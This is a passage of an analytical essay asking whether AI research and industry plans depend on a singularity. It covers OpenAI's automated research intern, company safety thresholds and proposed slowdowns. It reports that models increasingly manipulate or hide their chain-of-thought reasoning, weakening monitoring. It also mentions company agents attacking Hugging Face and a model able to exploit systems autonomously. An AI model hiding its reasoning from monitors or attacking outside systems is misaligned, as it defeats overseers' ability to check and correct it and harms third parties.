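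The choice between AGI and acceptable risk is a little artificial, because someone could want an AGI with acceptable risks. Still, fewer than a quarter of the respondents put AGI first, and presumably even fewer would have chosen a singularity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could fairly reply that nearly half of that profession could stop calling AGI its goal without affecting the handful of companies that own most of the computing power. Those companies' stated goals are a separate question, and they have become much more explicit.

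A newer survey suggests that researchers have grown warier. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This isn't directly comparable with the 70% who opposed a halt in the AAAI survey, since slowing down is a milder step than halting. But it is hard to describe researchers as aiming at a singularity when most of them want to slow the work that might produce one.

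### Which research would stop

One way to tell whether research depends on a singularity is to ask whether it would continue if a singularity were proved impossible, for example because intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level. A team training a model to find tumours on scans would carry on as before. So would people working on translation, speech recognition, warehouse robots and nearly everything in the papers that Birhane and colleagues coded.

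Even the automation of AI research would largely continue if no one expected a singularity. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A company would want that saving whether or not the machines went on to design better machines, just as a car maker buys a welding robot without expecting it to redesign the factory.

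The AI research that depends most on the possibility of a singularity is a branch of AI safety. Researchers in this branch study how to keep a machine's motives intact while it rewrites itself, or how to control a system far more intelligent than its operators. Their work would lose most of its purpose if no such system could exist. Many of them are trying to prevent a singularity or make it less dangerous.

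Even researchers who work on controlling an intelligence explosion don't have to assume that one will happen. If they think there is a 10% chance of one within two years of human-level AI, the research could be worth a great deal. The claim that AI research assumes a singularity will happen is therefore the weakest part of the charge. It is false of most AI research, and a modest probability is enough to justify the work it comes closest to describing.

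Very large investments are harder to judge by the same test, because a data centre that would pay for itself by supplying office software might be a reckless purchase at ten times the size.

### Money and recruits

The claim that the prospect of a singularity attracts money has the best historical support, at least for the years when few people would fund AGI for any other reason. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, repeats their claim that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That total covers several movements with different aims, so it is a poor measure of spending on a singularity. DeepMind's introduction to Thiel at a Singularity Summit is better evidence that the prospect attracts money, though it is a single case.

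AI companies now raise money from more ordinary sources. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while their companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing. Those investors may not be betting on a singularity. Another interviewee, a professor from China, said that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and just wanted to make money, and that people there generally thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or many years away. This is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, a country can build highly competitive AI without the belief in an intelligence explosion that supposedly drives the AI race.

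The belief probably does more to attract people. Several interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading laboratories. That would produce the contrast Field and colleagues found even if nobody changed their mind after arriving. New employees would also hear the idea mostly from colleagues who joined because they already accepted it. More sceptical interviewees added that companies that answer to investors have a reason to exaggerate.

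This kind of selection makes agreement inside a company weak evidence for the belief, because employees would agree whether or not the reasons were good. It does not make the belief false. Many rocket engineers took up the subject because they had read Jules Verne, but their designs were still tested in flight.

### The arguments people have published

People have made the case for a singularity, so the words "without argument" are wrong if they mean that nobody has. Good gave an argument in 1965, Chalmers set one out in numbered premises, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote at length about what might speed up or slow down an intelligence explosion. Economists and forecasters have since turned the argument into equations with measurable terms. The AI researcher François Chollet argued against it in 2017. He said that science already improves itself, since each discovery provides tools for the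 next, yet advances at a roughly steady pace because the remaining problems get harder. Thorstad made a similar case at greater length.

The charge is more accurate about individuals. Someone can work for years on a system meant to automate AI research without having read any of this literature. People in every field rely on arguments they have never checked, just as most engineers rely on steel strengths that someone else measured. This does no harm if the arguments are sound, but the arguments for an intelligence explosion are unfinished, because researchers have only rough estimates of how fast improvements get harder to find. An engineer who treats the conclusion as settled is more confident than the literature justifies.

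The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave their own experience as a reason. One recalled how good the models had been two and four years earlier, and said all the arguments people made then about what AI would never do "just turned out to be false". That is a decent reason to distrust confident predictions of a limit, but a much weaker reason to expect runaway improvement, because AI could keep surprising sceptics every year while improving at a constant rate.

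Scepticism about a singularity can also rest on unexamined assumptions. The 2009 AAAI panel reported its scepticism in one sentence, without explaining why. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism was part of academic culture, and that people took a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Another interviewee thought academics avoided the subject partly because they feared losing funding. Avoiding the subject for that reason doesn't show that an intelligence explosion won't happen.

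A better test of whether someone is merely assuming something is whether they can say what would change their mind. In 22 of the 25 interviews, researchers discussed milestones to watch for or evidence that would shift their views. One researcher at a leading company pointed to METR's measurements of task length and guessed that AI might need another five doublings to reach 40-hour tasks. Fifteen months later, the best models had reached about that length.

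## Self-improving AI in company plans

Companies have to spend money based on their expectations, so their plans can show their aims more clearly than a survey of researchers can. Most of the leading AI companies promise AGI or superintelligence, though none mentions a singularity in its mission statement. Several also want AI that does AI research, which is the loop at the centre of Good's argument.

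### What the companies want to build

| Company | Stated aim | What it means by this | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits everyone, and an automated AI researcher | AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Prosperity, and help in making AI safe |
| Anthropic | A safe transition through "transformative AI" | No fixed test | Others will build it anyway, perhaps less carefully |
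| Google DeepMind | AGI, built responsibly | AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | Faster science and medicine |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | AI that helps people pursue their own goals | Individual freedom |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Very advanced AI that stays within limits | Benefits without loss of control |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence and no other product | No published definition | The most important technical problem of our time |

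Companies use "superintelligence" to mean nearly opposite things. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, wants capabilities that work in service of "people and humanity", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. When he announced the plan in November 2025, he rejected an unbounded, highly autonomous system and preferred AI for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A machine that surpassed doctors only at diagnosis would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

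For some start-ups, self-improving AI is itself the goal. Recursive Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, has raised $650 million, and Inherent, founded by former DeepMind researchers, has raised $50 million. Both figures come from 杨's report *AI面临失控？* on a Chinese financial news site.

People at the same company can also disagree about self-improving AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly, and that superintelligence was in sight. Later that year, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) called self-improvement a goal that excites the field but is "fraught with danger". They would rather build AI that does research with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments. They think this would be safer and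 easier to achieve.

In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he did not expect a "Singularity", in which superior intelligence transforms the world within days. He thought that experiments, physical limits and human institutions would slow the change. But he did expect AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. His co-founder Jack Clark now says the singularity has begun, and Amodei's prediction fits Clark's definition of one.

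OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives two reasons for building superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders expected it to lead to a much better world than people can imagine today. They also thought that stopping it would be risky and difficult, because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are able to try. This second reason is close to Vinge's 1993 argument. It might justify building superintelligence before someone worse does, but it is not a reason to want superintelligence.

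### An intern by September 2026

OpenAI has the most specific plan. In October 2025, Altman said on a livestream that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program" (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). He also said that the dates were internal goals and that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them.

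By June 2026 the automated researcher was the first of OpenAI's three main goals, ahead of accelerating the economy and giving everyone a personal AGI. Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave two reasons for it in *Built for broad benefit*. They believed that AI doing AI research would soon determine the pace of progress, and that people would need AI's help to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend and value. But their description of March 2028 was more modest. They wrote that by then AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

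On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first date. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

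Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. That is about 25 hours per eight-hour workday, or an average of roughly one agent running round the clock for each researcher at work.

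Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent that takes eight hours to do a one-hour job is credited with a full day's work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI concedes that it also had far more computing power by then.

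OpenAI's figures on what the agents can do are more informative. The agents succeeded more often in July than in January at tasks of several lengths, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Agents did more work in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

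Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself. This objection to the procedure is fair, but OpenAI's claim is still believable because the definition is modest and METR's separate tests show the best models finishing tasks that take a person about a week.

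It will be harder to judge whether OpenAI has met the second target. OpenAI says the automated researcher will work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions. Suppose that in March 2028 AI writes all the code and runs all the experiments, while people still choose every question. OpenAI would have reached the "significant fraction" of June 2026, but few people would call the system a legitimate researcher.

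### The same ability as a danger

When OpenAI announced that it had its intern, it also admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The company says that its reasons for automating research don't mean that rapid self-improvement is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Yet it ends by calling progress towards aligned self-improvement important for its mission. Both statements can be true if OpenAI wants the process to be slow and supervised. In that case, the speed matters as much as the goal, but the plan gives dates only for reaching the goal.

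Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the danger in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay the company published the same day. He says OpenAI checks on its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and that this is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with conversations and tool use, which developers have to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down. A company that automates its research with such models will be relying on models whose motives it is less and less able to check.

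Some employees have left over the push for self-improving AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit the industry in September because he feared that companies were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), he thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

#### Thresholds for automated research

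The leading companies have written safety frameworks, which set levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each level requires. Three of these frameworks cover the ability to speed up AI research. The table gives the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
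|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Can do all the work of a junior remote researcher (2025 version) | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | Can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost |

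Crossing a lower threshold mostly requires tighter security against theft of the model. At OpenAI's higher threshold, called Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy once included a similar promise to pause, but the company weakened it in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

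All of these thresholds concern how much AI can do or how fast research goes, and none requires research to keep accelerating. If AI made research five times as fast and it stayed at that speed for a decade, OpenAI's higher threshold would apply even without a runaway. That is sensible for a warning, since anyone who waited for proof of a runaway would probably be too late to act.

OpenAI's target is also close to the Critical level for self-improvement, where its own rules may require it to stop. If the AI researcher it wants by March 2028 can work without people, that system will have reached the Critical level. OpenAI can therefore set this date and still follow its rules only if it is willing to miss the date.

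An OpenAI model has already crossed one Critical threshold, though for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* says that with the right tools, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run the model, strengthened its safeguards, and began releasing it in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had also started rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. The extra cost shows that the rules had some effect, but a company that can rewrite its limits as its models approach them is constrained mainly by its own judgement.

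### Calls to slow down

In the same essay, Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which he wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

By late September several other industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body for the industry, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

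In November, OpenAI proposed two principles: evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

#### Is the appeal contradictory?

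Kahn finds Pachocki's argument circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, goes further and argues that someone who says both that his own company must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will only ever act on the first claim.

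Pachocki says that OpenAI focuses on self-improvement because that is the only way to stay at the frontier, and that greatly accelerating research may still be the wrong choice for researchers as a whole. I don't think these claims conflict. A country can keep its missiles while sincerely proposing a treaty to abolish everyone's. But the commentary is right about the practical result, because without a similar agreement among AI developers, OpenAI will keep focusing on self-improvement.

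Its objection about alignment is harder to answer. Pachocki wants to use automated researchers to solve alignment, though he admits that people are losing the ability to monitor such systems. People can sometimes check work they couldn't have done, as they did with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a model has good values, so an automated researcher could propose a flawed alignment method and its supervisors might not notice.

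The Chinese commentary also argues that a slowdown would lock in America's lead, because a pursuer who slows down never catches up. The leader would stay ahead if every company had to halve its speed, but if no company could build AI above a certain level of ability, the leader would have to wait at that level while the others caught up. OpenAI's November principles are closer to a limit on ability, so this objection applies less to them.

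Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right if the limits rise whenever models improve. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards could be a stronger constraint, provided someone outside the company can refuse permission.

#### What a pause did

OpenAI has also tried slowing down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted Astra, and within a week researchers were using 59.2% less computing power for this kind of training on Astra-class models. But their use of other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. By these figures, total computing for this training fell by only about 2%.

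A limit on one model may therefore do little to slow AI research overall, because researchers still use the chips. They might do safety work, but they might also test ideas on smaller models and apply the results to the large one when the restriction ends. OpenAI says that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

### How an expectation becomes a target

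Altman initially said OpenAI's dates were plausible, and eleven months later the company was reporting whether it had met them. Sociologists have studied this kind of change in other technologies. In the 1990s, the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described how a promise becomes a requirement. Researchers say something may be possible, others accept it as an opportunity, and it goes onto an agenda. Once money and careers depend on that agenda, people have to deliver what they had only called possible.

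Van Lente and Arie Rip studied membrane technology, the use of thin filters to separate substances. Researchers had worked on filters for purposes as different as cleaning water and treating blood. When they and policy makers began to present this work as a single promising field, the Dutch government supported it with a research programme. The programme then had to produce results, and researchers could get money by describing their work as membrane technology, so the claims about the field's promise helped to create the field.

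Recursive self-improvement may be going through the same stages. Writing code, running experiments and fixing broken servers are ordinary work at any software company, but OpenAI now also counts them as progress towards self-improvement. It wants governments to require every developer to report such progress. The programmer Willison (2026) joked that self-improvement is OpenAI's "new AGI". The comparison is apt because a new name can give a company a new goal just as people start to say it has reached the old one.

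In a 2006 review, Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, called expectations "performative", meaning that they help bring about the situations they describe. A promise attracts investors, lets suppliers know what to prepare for, and gives rivals a reason to hurry. Pachocki's statement that automated research is the only way to stay at the frontier is an example. If every leading company believes this, each has to automate its research, and the belief becomes true even if it wasn't at first.

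Borup and colleagues also report that people at some distance from the research are often more confident in it than the researchers, who know its difficulties. AI doesn't fit this pattern well, since the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were more confident than the academics. The company researchers had seen the best models, but they also had more incentive to believe in them.

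In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba takes a harsher view of such promises. He argues that vague speculation about AGI and the singularity drives what the industry does and helps it overpromise. He is right that the speculation has practical effects, but it can also turn out to be correct, and OpenAI did produce something that fits its definition of an intern. The sociology of these expectations explains why people pursue a promise, but not whether it is possible to keep.

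### Moore's law as a shared schedule

Moore's law is the best-known expectation that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year. He predicted that it would rise from about 60 in 1965 to 65,000 by 1975, or ten doublings. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years.

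Chip makers then began to plan by it. A new generation of chips needs new optical equipment, chemicals and design software, which come from different companies and take years to develop. A company that makes the optical equipment can lose sales by finishing before chip makers need it or after a rival has supplied them. From the early 1990s, American chip companies published a joint roadmap of what each generation would require and when. It became international in 1998 and ran until 2016. Entries in red showed where nobody yet knew how to manufacture what the schedule called for, so suppliers and universities could see which problems to work on.

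Moore's law therefore held partly because thousands of people worked to keep to it. This makes it a doubtful example for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which suggests that technology advances by itself. A company can also use a growth curve as a target without believing that it will continue forever, as chip engineers did when they planned the next generation knowing that transistors couldn't become smaller than atoms.

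#### Does the comparison hold?

Like the chip roadmap, OpenAI's plan gives dates for things that nobody yet knew how to make. But outsiders can count the transistors on a chip, so a chip company couldn't falsely claim to be on schedule. OpenAI both defined its intern and did the measuring itself. Nobody can measure how much of a singularity has happened.

Even the chip industry's measures became less exact over time. Companies used to name each generation of chips after the size of a physical feature, but by the time they sold "7-nanometre" chips, the name was a marketing term and no important part of the transistor had to be 7 nanometres long. Engineers could still check the names by counting transistors.

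The chip roadmap was also a joint plan that companies used to coordinate their investments. OpenAI chose its own dates, and its rivals learn about them from announcements. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the closest equivalent, Pachocki's proposal in November that all the leading companies measure their models by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words that actually came next, then

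perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Chip makers used their shared measure to keep up their pace of progress, whereas Pachocki wants a measure that would help the AI industry agree on limits.

Outsiders could check a model's perplexity if companies agreed on the texts and kept them out of the training data. But perplexity is less suitable for OpenAI's principle that there should be limits on superintelligence "relative to people". In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did, and those models couldn't do research. Developers can also make a model much better at long tasks by rewarding it for success, without making it better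 at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still automate its research.

### A runaway in the budget

The companies' plans make the most sense if AI will do much of the work of AI research. It is less clear whether they also depend on runaway self-improvement.

Suppose a company pays 2,000 researchers $1 million a year each and spends $6 billion on chips for research agents. The chips last four years. If the agents take over half the work, the company saves $4 billion over that time, $2 billion less than the chips cost, even before electricity. It might still buy them because better models will reach customers sooner, a benefit it could estimate from past sales. If that estimate doesn't cover the gap, the company is counting on the agents to improve their successors by much more than people could. The same project could therefore be a normal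 investment at $3 billion but make sense at $60 billion only if the company expects runaway self-improvement.

Runaway self-improvement would also change a company's schedule for new models. If the next generation takes six months to develop, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the sixth will take about six weeks. A company that expected this would have to decide how to test a model's safety in six weeks, or work out which part of the process would stop the acceleration. If it expected only useful automation, it could plan a new model every six months and assume that each would cost less or do more.

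OpenAI's public roadmap gives two dates, eighteen months apart, and nothing after them. The company may have private plans, but its public ones don't describe runaway improvement. Pachocki expects the present speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, with further jumps in ability "of equal or larger magnitude". Equal jumps at equal intervals would be steady growth. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki has since warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. That is closer to an intelligence explosion, though the breakthroughs could also stop.

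OpenAI's research priorities are the best evidence that it is betting on more than saving labour. Pachocki says the company could make its models better at mathematics if it concentrated on that, but it gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research because they are more urgent. OpenAI is giving up an immediate gain in one field for a general ability to do research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, takes the essay to show that people can steer progress and have so far steered it towards self-improvement. Pachocki also suggests the contrary, that the technology is heading there by itself, when he calls self-improvement the "natural conclusion" of continued progress.

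The choice would still make sense without a runaway, because a company with automated researchers would be far ahead of one without them even if its progress gradually slowed. OpenAI's research plan therefore requires Good's loop to work, but not to speed up. Its safety framework treats a speed-up as a serious possibility, which doesn't require anyone to expect one.

The start-ups probably depend more on runaway self-improvement than the largest companies do. Recursive Superintelligence's $650 million is small compared with what those companies spend on chips. If self-improvement brings only steady gains, companies with far more computing power should gain more from it. An investor who expects the start-up to overtake them has to believe that it will find a much better method, or that its software will improve itself fast enough to make up for having fewer chips.
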